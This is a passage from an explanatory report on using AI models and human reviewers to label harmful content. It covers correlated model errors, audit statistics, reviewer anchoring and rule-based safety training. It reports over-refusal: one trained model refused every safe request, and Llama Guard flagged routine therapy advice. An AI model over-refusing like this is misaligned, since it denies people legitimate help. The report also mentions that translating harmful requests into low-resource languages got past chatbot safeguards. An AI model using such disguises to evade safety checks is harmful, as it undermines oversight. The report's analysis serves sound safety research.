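Deliberate disguise is different because the person writing the request is looking for the model's confident errors. Someone who finds a wording that the model labels safe can reuse or share it, so a rare error can soon become common. The students who relabeled the AIMS prompts overturned "safe" labels much more often on disguised prompts than on others. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which disguising harmful English requests just by translating them into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a chatbot's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That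 experiment tested the chatbot's answers, not its labels, and the model is long out of date.

### How routing can widen gaps between groups

Confident errors fall more heavily on some groups, so having people review only the uncertain items can help those groups less than others. Suppose a model labels 9,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect. It makes more errors on the dialect, and its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy there, while in standard English its errors tend to be low-confidence. If people review the least confident fifth of each group and correct every error they see, they will fix only about a fifth of the dialect errors but a larger share of the standard English ones.

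| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Posts people review | 1,800, including 720 errors | 200, including 60 errors |
| Errors among the remaining posts | 180 of 7,200 (2.5%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

The overall error rate on posts the model labels alone falls from 12% to about 5%, but the error rate on dialect speakers' posts goes from three times the rate on other users' posts to 12 times.

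In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that letting a model skip the items it is least sure about can widen accuracy gaps between groups. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, skipping half the items raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for one group of examples, but only from 65% to 75% for the group that started out worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On photos of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell, because the model was more often wrong about that group when it was more confident.

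One of the study's five datasets consisted of online comments labeled for toxicity, grouped by label and by whether the comment mentioned Christianity. As the model skipped more comments, its accuracy on the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. The models are from 2020, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current systems. But whatever the model's age, routing helps a group only to the extent that low confidence identifies the errors on that group's posts.

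When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate on every group, skipping uncertain items improved accuracy for every group. Training a model this way requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and platforms often don't have that information.

### Would a second model catch them?

The usual remedy is to have two models label everything, accept the labels on which they agree, and send the rest to people. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this method to transcribe French medical directories from the late 19th century and gives the argument for it. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. Error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% would leave about 0.4%:

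0.087 × 0.044 ≈ 0.004

Comparing two models' answers catches errors in addresses and surnames better than errors in harm labels. Two models that misread an address will probably produce different wrong addresses, and the disagreement reveals the error. If the only labels are "harmful" and "acceptable", two models that are both wrong about an item always agree, so the method depends on their errors being independent.

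In other fields, different models clearly tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies, so using several models to catch errors may work less well as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the overlap at 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

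None of these figures applies directly to harm labels. But nearly all the systems in the reclaimed-slur test failed on the same slur, and all three safety models in the language test were weakest in Arabic and Hindi, which suggests that harm labelers share weaknesses too.

Even a moderate correlation makes a large difference. If two models each mislabel a share *p* of items and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

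P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If each model's error rate *p* were 5% and their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 2,500 of a million items. With a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on 26,250. People would review the 47,500 items on which the models disagreed, and could correct nearly half of the first model's 50,000 errors. That review is well worth doing, but a platform that assumed independent errors would accept more than ten times as many shared errors as it expected.

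The models may also disagree so often that people can't review every disagreement. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic label 32,460 safety examples. The models disagreed on 12,327 of them (38%). That count includes examples that all three called unsafe but placed in different categories of harm, so they disagreed less often about whether an example was safe. People settled the disputed examples, and the researchers accepted the models' labels on the other 20,133. They describe the resulting benchmark as human-annotated, but it treats any mistake that all three models shared as a correct answer.

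Many disagreements between models come from different policies rather than difficult items. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three moderation models on the same material. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of it, Google's flagged 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which its policy classifies as unsafe but therapists routinely give. If Llama Guard had been the second model in a system that sends disagreements to human reviewers, they would have spent most of their time on ordinary therapy.

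Giving both models the platform's own policy should help, but some safety models don't follow it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested this with Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard often failed to flag insults and nudity that the policy covered and that Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, had flagged. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 combinations of model and instructions for judging safety and found an average kappa of only 0.47 between them. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the results about as much as switching models did.

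### What a random audit can show

Comparing models can't reveal the errors they share, so Yi also recommends that people check a random sample of the items the models agree on. People can audit any auto-labeled queue in the same way, giving each item the same chance of selection regardless of the model's confidence.

Suppose people check 300 random items and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, it is

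0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, it rules out error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A queue of a million items could still contain about 10,000 errors. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 items without an error.

A clean audit is even less informative when harmful items are rare. If 0.3% of a queue is harmful, a model that approved everything would be right 99.7% of the time, and an audit of 300 items would find no errors about 40% of the time. A platform that wants to know how much harmful content gets through has to check many more approved items, or search for likely misses as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2.

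The same arithmetic hides errors that affect small groups. If 1% of posts are in a particular dialect, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. A model that mislabels 30% of such posts would get all three right about a third of the time:

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

The problem would barely show in the overall error rate, even if that rate were measured perfectly. If the dialect makes up 1% of posts and the model is wrong on 30% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 1.3%. The audit therefore has to take a separate, large enough sample of the dialect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, an audit needs about 200 cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a group whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. A platform that wants separate figures for misses and false alarms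 needs that many harmful and that many harmless cases from each group.

Checking many groups creates the opposite risk, of finding gaps that aren't there. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a model with the same 10% error rate in ten languages. With 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance. With 400 cases per language, they differed by 4.6 points. A platform should compare the gap it finds with the gap it would expect if every language had the same error rate.

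Auditors also need to understand the content they check. An auditor who mistakes a reclaimed slur for an attack will confirm the model's error, and more such judgments would only make the wrong label look more certain.

### Correcting the model's totals

An audit can also correct the model's estimate of how much content is harmful. The method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, starts with the model's average over the whole queue and adds the average difference between human and model labels in a random sample:

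estimate = model's average on all items + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Here a harmful label counts as 1 and an acceptable one as 0. Suppose a model flags 4% of a million posts, and people then label 2,000 random ones. They find 40 harmful posts that the model missed, each a difference of +1, and 10 harmless posts that it flagged, each a difference of −1. The average difference is 30 / 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is

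4% + 1.5% = 5.5%

The margin of error is about 0.7 points either way. With the 2,000 human labels alone, it would be about 1 point, and narrowing it to 0.7 would take more than 4,000 human labels. The model's labels are useful here even though they are biased, because people only have to measure how far off they are. If the model's labels hardly tracked the human ones, the combined estimate could be worse than one based on the human labels alone.

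The correction is reliable only if the sample is random, since a sample of low-confidence posts could miss most of the difference. The numbers of misses and false alarms should be reported with the correction, because the two kinds of error cancel out in it. If people had found 30 of each, the correction would have been zero, even though the model had mislabeled 3% of the posts.

In the worked example, the counts imply that the model approved about 20,000 harmful posts in the full queue and flagged about 5,000 harmless ones. The audit identifies only 50 of those errors. To find more, people would have to look for what the 50 have in common, such as a dialect or a new code word, and search the queue for similar posts.

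## How AI suggestions and filtered queues change human judgment

An audit can correct a model's labels only if the auditor's judgment is independent, meaning the auditor would give the same label whatever the model said. Showing people the model's label can weaken that independence, and so can letting the model choose what they see. Tired reviewers may accept suggestions without much thought, and some paid labelers secretly ask a chatbot for the answer.

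### What happened when people saw GPT-4's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment. In its preregistered experiment, 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work involved 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Workers chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, applied to each excerpt. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

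A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 people chose | 24% | 56–65% |
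| GPT-4's labels that all 5 people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common when the form highlighted GPT-4's answers. Telling people that the list came from AI made little difference.

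Workers who saw the suggestions took longer, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions' quality. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. In a smaller repeat with conversations from Boston, suggestions again saved no time and did not clearly raise workers' confidence in their answers.

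The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the conversations. Without help, the workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, but they found 19 when they had GPT-4's list. A health department reading the second set of labels would get quite a different idea of what persuades people.

Some of this shift may have been an improvement, because people can easily overlook one of 20 themes and a list can remind them of it. The experiment had no expert answers, so we can't tell useful reminders from deference to the AI. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, which had an answer key, the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

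Finding themes in a conversation is also different from judging harm. A moderator usually has fewer labels to choose from and a policy to apply, so the effect of AI suggestions could be smaller. The closest evidence from live moderation is Google's trial of highlighting possible violations, in which accuracy rose, but the trial had no unaided comparison group. There is still good reason to expect anchoring on borderline posts, because suggestions influence people most when they are plausible, and both "harmful" and "acceptable" are usually plausible labels for these posts.

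### Grading a model against its own suggestions

When Schroeder and colleagues showed workers GPT-4's labels, the workers' own labels moved toward the model's. Because the workers' labels were treated as correct, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its labels had not changed. When workers saw Llama 3.1 70B's labels instead, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Suppose a model and independent reviewers agree on a share *a* of items. If reviewers see the model's label first and give in on a share *s* of the items where they would have disagreed, the measured agreement becomes

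*a* + *s*(1 − *a*)

Suppose an old model would agree with independent reviewers on 70% of 1,000 borderline posts. If reviewers switch to the old model's label on half of the 300 disagreements, its measured agreement rises to 85%. The developer then uses the reviewers' labels to test a new model, which agrees with independent reviewers on 75% of posts and whose mistakes are unrelated to the old model's. On the 150 posts where reviewers switched, the new model is marked wrong whenever it matches their original judgment.

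| | Agreement with independent labels | Agreement with labels the old model suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 85% |
| New model | 75% | 67.5% |

The developer would keep the worse model.

Random audits have the same problem. In the earlier example, an audit that found 40 misses and 10 false alarms raised the estimated share of harmful content from 4% to 5.5%. If the auditors had seen the model's labels and accepted half of those errors, they would have reported 20 misses and 5 false alarms, and the estimate would have been 4.75%. The margin of error would also have shrunk from about 0.7 points to 0.5, making the less accurate estimate look more precise.

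Agreement between reviewers also stops being good evidence that a label is right. Five people who see the same AI suggestion may agree because of it, so a post that would otherwise have divided them looks clear-cut. A platform that relies on disagreement to find gaps in its policy would miss any gap that post would have revealed.

Using another model for the second check doesn't avoid anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), an AI judge's accuracy on 219 items fell from 76% to 68% when the records included a wrong earlier label. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either agreed with unaided people. An independent human label can therefore reveal disagreements that a second model would not, but this benefit shrinks if the person sees the first model's answer before labeling.

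### When clear examples become rare

People can lose their independence without seeing any suggestion, because their standards adjust to what they have been looking at. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200, and these students began to call purplish dots blue even though they had earlier called them not blue. Students who saw a steady mix did not make this shift.

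The effect appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent and paid them for it, or made the change sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. In another experiment, 48 students judged whether faces were threatening. Those for whom threatening faces became rare began to see neutral faces as threatening, while those who saw a steady mix did not.

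The last experiment is the closest to moderation. The researchers wrote short proposals for scientific studies, and a separate group rated how ethical each one was. Then 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 of them. At first, a third of the proposals were plainly unethical. For half the students, that share fell in steps to about 4%, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had accepted earlier. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch but was described as a remedy for itching.

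These were small groups of Harvard students, and later evidence is mixed. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications with colors. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated a version in which women judged whether pictured bodies were overweight. It found no clear effect among 201 participants, but they saw few of the ambiguous pictures on which a shift was most likely, so this result is weak evidence against the theory. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that other researchers found the effect in judgments of women's bodies but not men's.

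Older research found the opposite pattern. Airport screeners and radiologists miss more weapons and tumors when these are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference to whether people learn the right answer. They had 51 people judge dots with and without feedback while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are rarely saying "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious.

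Feedback can't be the whole explanation. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them before each block what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

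### Which way a filtered queue might push reviewers

No published study seems to have tested these effects on content moderators, so any prediction about a filtered queue is an inference. Moderators who get little immediate feedback are more like the 2018 participants than like people who learn the right answer after every item.

One explanation for the 2018 results is that people judge an item by its place in the range of items they see. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category as it became rarer reduced or removed the shift. In a crude version of this explanation, reviewers would label everything in the upper half of the range as harmful on the severity scale from earlier. Suppose the policy puts the line at 5.

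| What the filter removes | Severity of items people see | Where reviewers draw the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–10 | 5 |
| Plainly harmful items | 0–8 | 4 |
| Plainly harmless items | 3–10 | 6.5 |
| Both | 3–8 | 5.5 |

Removing only the plainly harmful posts protects reviewers best, but it would make them stricter. They would start to label posts between 4 and 5 as harmful, and a chatbot trained on those labels would over-refuse. Pre-filtering, which removes plainly harmless posts, would make reviewers more lenient. In a queue of only borderline posts, these two effects oppose each other. If losing the plainly harmful posts as a comparison affects reviewers more, the remaining posts would look worse to them, and the likely result is over-refusal. But a queue that used to be 90% harmless has also lost most of its mild posts, which could make reviewers more lenient.

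Real reviewers have a written policy, so their threshold for calling a post harmful would presumably move less than it does in the table. But a small shift could build up if their labels are used to train the next filter. If reviewers become stricter, the new filter removes slightly milder posts as plainly harmful. The reviewers then see a milder queue and become stricter again. A platform could detect this by having people relabel an old set of posts every few months without telling them which posts are old.

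### Fatigue, practice and secret use of AI

Filtering also makes each remaining decision harder. In *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, Davidson (2025) had people and three frontier models choose between pairs of posts. When the posts matched on important features, the choice was harder, so people took longer and the models used more reasoning.

Suppose an easy post takes 10 seconds to review and a hard one takes a minute. A queue in which 90% of posts are easy then averages 15 seconds a post. One platform demanded that pace of its video reviewers. If AI handles the easy posts, the average rises to a minute, so a manager who keeps the old quota gives reviewers a quarter of the time they need for the hard ones.

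Earlier research cited in *Power Echoes* (2026) found that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. Moderators may concentrate on some kinds of abuse and become less sensitive to others. Accepting a suggested label is an easy way to get through a long shift, so anchoring may well be stronger in a tired professional than in an online worker reading 20 excerpts, though Schroeder and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it is.

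Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence is indirect. In the DeepMind study, raters who worked without AI became much more accurate with practice. Reviewers who mostly approve AI suggestions get less practice making their own decisions, and new staff who never see obvious cases may not learn what the policy was written to prevent. This doesn't establish that experienced reviewers lose the skills they already have, or how quickly that would happen.

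Some labelers use AI on their own initiative. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who help improve OpenAI's models, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said that companies had fired people for using AI to do the work. One contractor admitted to using AI, described needing "a little boost", and shared an apparent termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

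These contractors rate and improve chatbot answers in general, and Cox gives no figure for how many use AI, so the report can't show how much harm labeling is affected. It does show that paying a person doesn't guarantee a human judgment. A developer could pay people to check an AI labeler and unknowingly compare its labels with another model's, or with its own.

It is difficult to catch contractors using AI to do their work. An internal document tells the people who check that work to avoid AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern. The signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The first two can appear in a written critique, but when a contractor just clicks "harmful", speed is the only one of these signs available.

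Test questions with known answers don't catch workers who rely on a chatbot if the chatbot answers them correctly. To catch these workers, a developer would have to include cases that experts find clear but common models get wrong, such as some reclaimed slurs. An honest worker may miss a few of these, so only a consistent match with a model's mistakes would be suspicious.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Ordinary test questions do catch people who answer at random. Someone guessing on ten questions with two options each has only about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right.

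### Judging before seeing the model's label

The simplest protection against anchoring is to record a person's label before showing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what people's messages reveal about them, did this for more than 10,000 items. The model's labels were still useful afterward. In one case, the model flagged the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which annotators had missed. An expert then reviewed the cases where people and the model disagreed.

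This is an example of the practice, not a test of it, but the case for it is mostly logical, since people can't be influenced by a label they haven't seen. Hiding the label protects only the first judgment. A person who then sees the model's label may still defer to it, so a platform should keep both answers. It can use the first to measure the model and the second to decide what happens to the post. Comparing the two answers also shows how often people change their minds.

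Schroeder and colleagues found no time savings from having reviewers approve AI suggestions, although speed is the expected advantage over asking for a separate judgment. If reviewers need help before they decide, the DeepMind results support showing them evidence without a verdict.

### Mixing in clear cases with known answers

Epping and colleagues tested this on a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. The researchers set the share of these images that showed cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%. Among the other images, the share was always 20%.

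When 20% of the test items showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the unlabeled images were the same. A platform can therefore shift its reviewers' standards by changing only the test items. The direction it chooses depends on whether it is more worried about misses or false alarms.

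The researchers also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, and corrected the group's average using the images with known answers:

log odds after = α × log odds before + β

Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can move every item in one direction. With α = 1 and β = 0.7, for example, an image rated 40% likely to be cancerous moves to 57% and now counts as cancerous. The correction helped because the crowd had been underestimating the chance of cancer. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, a plain vote of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected average missed about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. Correcting each person's answers but not the group's average left far more misses.

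A cell is either cancerous or not, but a content policy doesn't settle whether every post is harmful. Test items for harm labels have to be cases that the policy does settle, so they can keep reviewers applying it consistently but can't show them how to judge the remaining posts. A correction learned from clear cases may also work poorly on borderline ones.

Scoring people against a majority verdict on contested posts would do damage. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) studied volunteers who rate explanatory notes on social media posts, before and after the platform began scoring the raters. Afterward, raters who had leaned toward the minority view moved toward the majority, and controversial content received relatively less attention. Other things may have changed over the same period, but people whose standing depends on matching the majority have a reason to hide a dissenting view.

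Clear cases can also distress reviewers, because some of them must be plainly harmful. A platform can choose cases that are easy to classify but not especially hard to view, such as an explicit written threat instead of a video of an attack.

### Rotation, breaks and time for reasons

The evidence for rotating reviewers between filtered and ordinary queues is mostly indirect. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, people who had just worked with feedback kept their stricter idea of "blue" in the next round, when they got no feedback. When the researchers repeated the experiment with shapes, the category did not widen at all in that second round. Time on a mixed queue with known answers might similarly steady a reviewer's standards for a while, though nobody in these studies tested a work schedule.

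Short breaks and extra time don't seem to be enough to keep people's standards steady. Levari and colleagues let participants rest after every 50 dots or faces, but the participants' standards still shifted. Each ethics proposal stayed on the screen until the student decided, so hurrying can't fully explain why students came to reject more proposals.

More time can still help with other problems, such as careless mistakes and missing context. It also lets reviewers write down why they chose a label. The students who labeled the AIMS prompts explained their choices in a sentence, and a model trained with those sentences did slightly better. The people responsible for the policy can also use written reasons to see whether two reviewers disagree about the facts or the rule.

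Many review screens let people accept an AI suggestion with one click but require an explanation to change it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) predicts that this extra work leads to fewer corrections, because survey respondents and annotators are known to learn which answers bring follow-up questions and avoid those answers. Asking for a reason with every verdict, or with a random sample of both acceptances and corrections, would remove this incentive to agree with the model.

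## Written rules in place of case-by-case labels

Anchoring, fatigue and shifting standards are reasons to ask people for fewer labels. A developer could instead have people write the policy and let a model apply it to every item, including the borderline ones. Bai and colleagues argue that this makes training easier to scrutinize. Anyone can read a list of rules and object to one of them, whereas the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels is impossible to summarize.

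In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) expected a model to be easier to set up than a large labeling team, quicker to redirect when the rules change, and more consistent as the volume of content grows. Willner had led the trust and safety team at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti had led the civic integrity team at Facebook.

Human labels can also miss the policy that the developer had in mind. Mu and colleagues give the example of the annotators who favored answers with a US suicide hotline, and blame such problems on instructions that leave room for personal preference. A bigger failure came from annotators with months of experience. When they compared answers to safe requests, only a third of those requests came with a refusal ranked as a bad answer, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The trained model then refused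 every safe request in the test set, even though the safety comparisons made up just 1% of the data behind its reward. To fix this, the researchers had to add refusals ranked as bad by hand.

Both failures began with incomplete instructions, so they are stronger evidence for improving the rules than for replacing people. Three methods go further and have a model apply the rules.

### Constitutional AI

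Anthropic's method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then corrects itself:

1. Software picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model what is harmful about its answer.
2. The model writes a critique, for example that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy.
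3. The model rewrites its answer to remove the harm.
4. The steps repeat with other principles until there are four revisions.

The researchers trained a new model on these revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. This model then wrote two answers to each risky request, and a separate model estimated the probability that each answer was the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. Those probabilities became the labels. The team trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

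The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were usually less harmful anyway. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference to the harmlessness score. A written critique is therefore weak evidence of why the model changed its answer.

Writing out its reasons before choosing also made the judging model overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the assistant otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. Too much training had a similar effect. Some assistants became harsh, or told nearly every user who made a risky request that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

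Crowd workers preferred these assistants to equally helpful ones trained on human harm labels, but the workers' instructions favored the AI labels. Anthropic told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas it had asked the workers who provided the human labels only which answer was less harmful. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a better definition of a good answer.

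### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues start from a more detailed policy than Anthropic's 16 principles. Their example policy assigns each request to a category, which determines whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy. They then break the desired answer into propositions, statements that a grader can mark true or false. An ideal brief refusal contains a short apology, states that the chatbot can't help, and does not criticize the user.

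Models answered these narrow questions more accurately than they rated an answer against the whole policy. The grader gives each proposition a probability of being true, φ, and each probability has a weight, *w*:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy fixes their order, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that make each better answer outscore each worse one by at least 1. The penalty for any pair is

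max(0, 1 + worse answer's reward − better answer's reward)

Suppose a polite refusal scores 2.0 and a judgmental one scores 1.2. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2. The procedure will then penalize judgmental language a little more.

The researchers used their 518 hand-labeled answers only to tune the grader's instructions, not to fit these weights. So the rules replaced most of the human safety labels, but the team still needed some to check that the grader applied the rules correctly.

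Researchers who knew the policy well then judged answers from three models without knowing which model had written each one:

| Training | Answers free of forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the first two columns with equal weight. A model with no safety training scores higher on it than the one trained on human safety labels, which is a good reason not to rely on it. Compared with human labels, the rules lowered needless refusals by 12.3 points and raised unsafe answers by 2.7 points. If those rates applied to equal numbers of requests, human labels would be better whenever an unsafe answer is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot users, an automated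 check found forbidden content in about 4% of answers from the rule-trained model and 0.2% of answers from the model trained on human labels.

The propositions also apply only after a request has been assigned to a category. An automated moderation model assigned the categories for the training requests, and human annotators disagreed with about 15% of its "comply" labels. Rule-Based Rewards therefore handles the style of a refusal much better than the decision whether to refuse. The paper assumes that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and treats how they reach that agreement as out of scope.

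### Deliberative alignment

In both of these methods, the trained model learns from scores and never has to learn the policy's text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text itself. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness. It gives the model risky requests along with the relevant parts of the policy, which the model reasons about before answering. A second model that can see the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the policy.

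OpenAI's published example is a borderline case in which no person labeled the request or the answer. A user asks, in a simple letter code, for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site so that the police can't find them. The o1 model decodes the message and notes that running the site might be legal. It calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed" and refuses because the user wants to avoid the police.

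OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to trick it, and that it refused harmless requests less often. Newer models have overtaken all four. The comparison also can't show how much of o1's advantage came from the training method rather than from its greater ability to reason.

| Method | What people write | What people label |
|---|---|---|
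| Constitutional AI | Principles, and 42,496 of the risky prompts | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness |
| Rule-Based Rewards | The policy, the propositions and the grader's instructions | 518 answers to tune the grader, plus comparisons of helpfulness |
| Deliberative alignment | The policy | No safety answers, though each prompt needs a safety category |

### How well models follow a detailed policy

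None of these results shows whether a model applies a real platform's policy as its writers intended. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tests this with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts that the researchers labeled under Bluesky's policy. The two main labelers agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Models received either the written policy, about 3,000 words long, or ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each type of violation.

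| Labeler, on 1,000 random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, full written policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, typical past decisions | 53% | 67% | 0.59 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Only about 27 of these posts broke the rules, so relabeling a few would change the scores noticeably. With the written policy, Gemini caught roughly 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others. It was far better than Bluesky's system at finding violations, but not accurate enough to remove posts by itself.

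Models that had only a short definition of each violation flagged many more posts than people did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving the best model past decisions as examples worked about as well as giving it detailed rules, but cost about three times as much. The researchers disagreed with about 16% of the decisions Bluesky had made on posts like these, so cleaner examples might have worked better than the written rules.

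The models usually gave the same label, and when they didn't, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Where Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision on each disputed post. The kappa between the two researchers was only 0.27, and on the rude-or-safe posts they chose the same answer just 40% of the time. That kappa isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.81, because choosing between two decisions is a different task from labeling. But it suggests that a detailed policy can leave two defensible readings of a borderline post. A platform that automates decisions on such posts adopts one model's reading, probably without anyone having chosen it.

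*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how models use rules. The researchers broke policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and 92 relations between rules. One rule may override another, as when a ban on depicting sexual violence has an exception for posts that condemn it. They then tested ten models on 2,166 image-text combinations.

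| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules apply (F1) | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how rules affect each other (F1) | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Tell whether there is enough information to decide (F1) | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide a case correctly in every context supplied | 35.4% | 84.2% |

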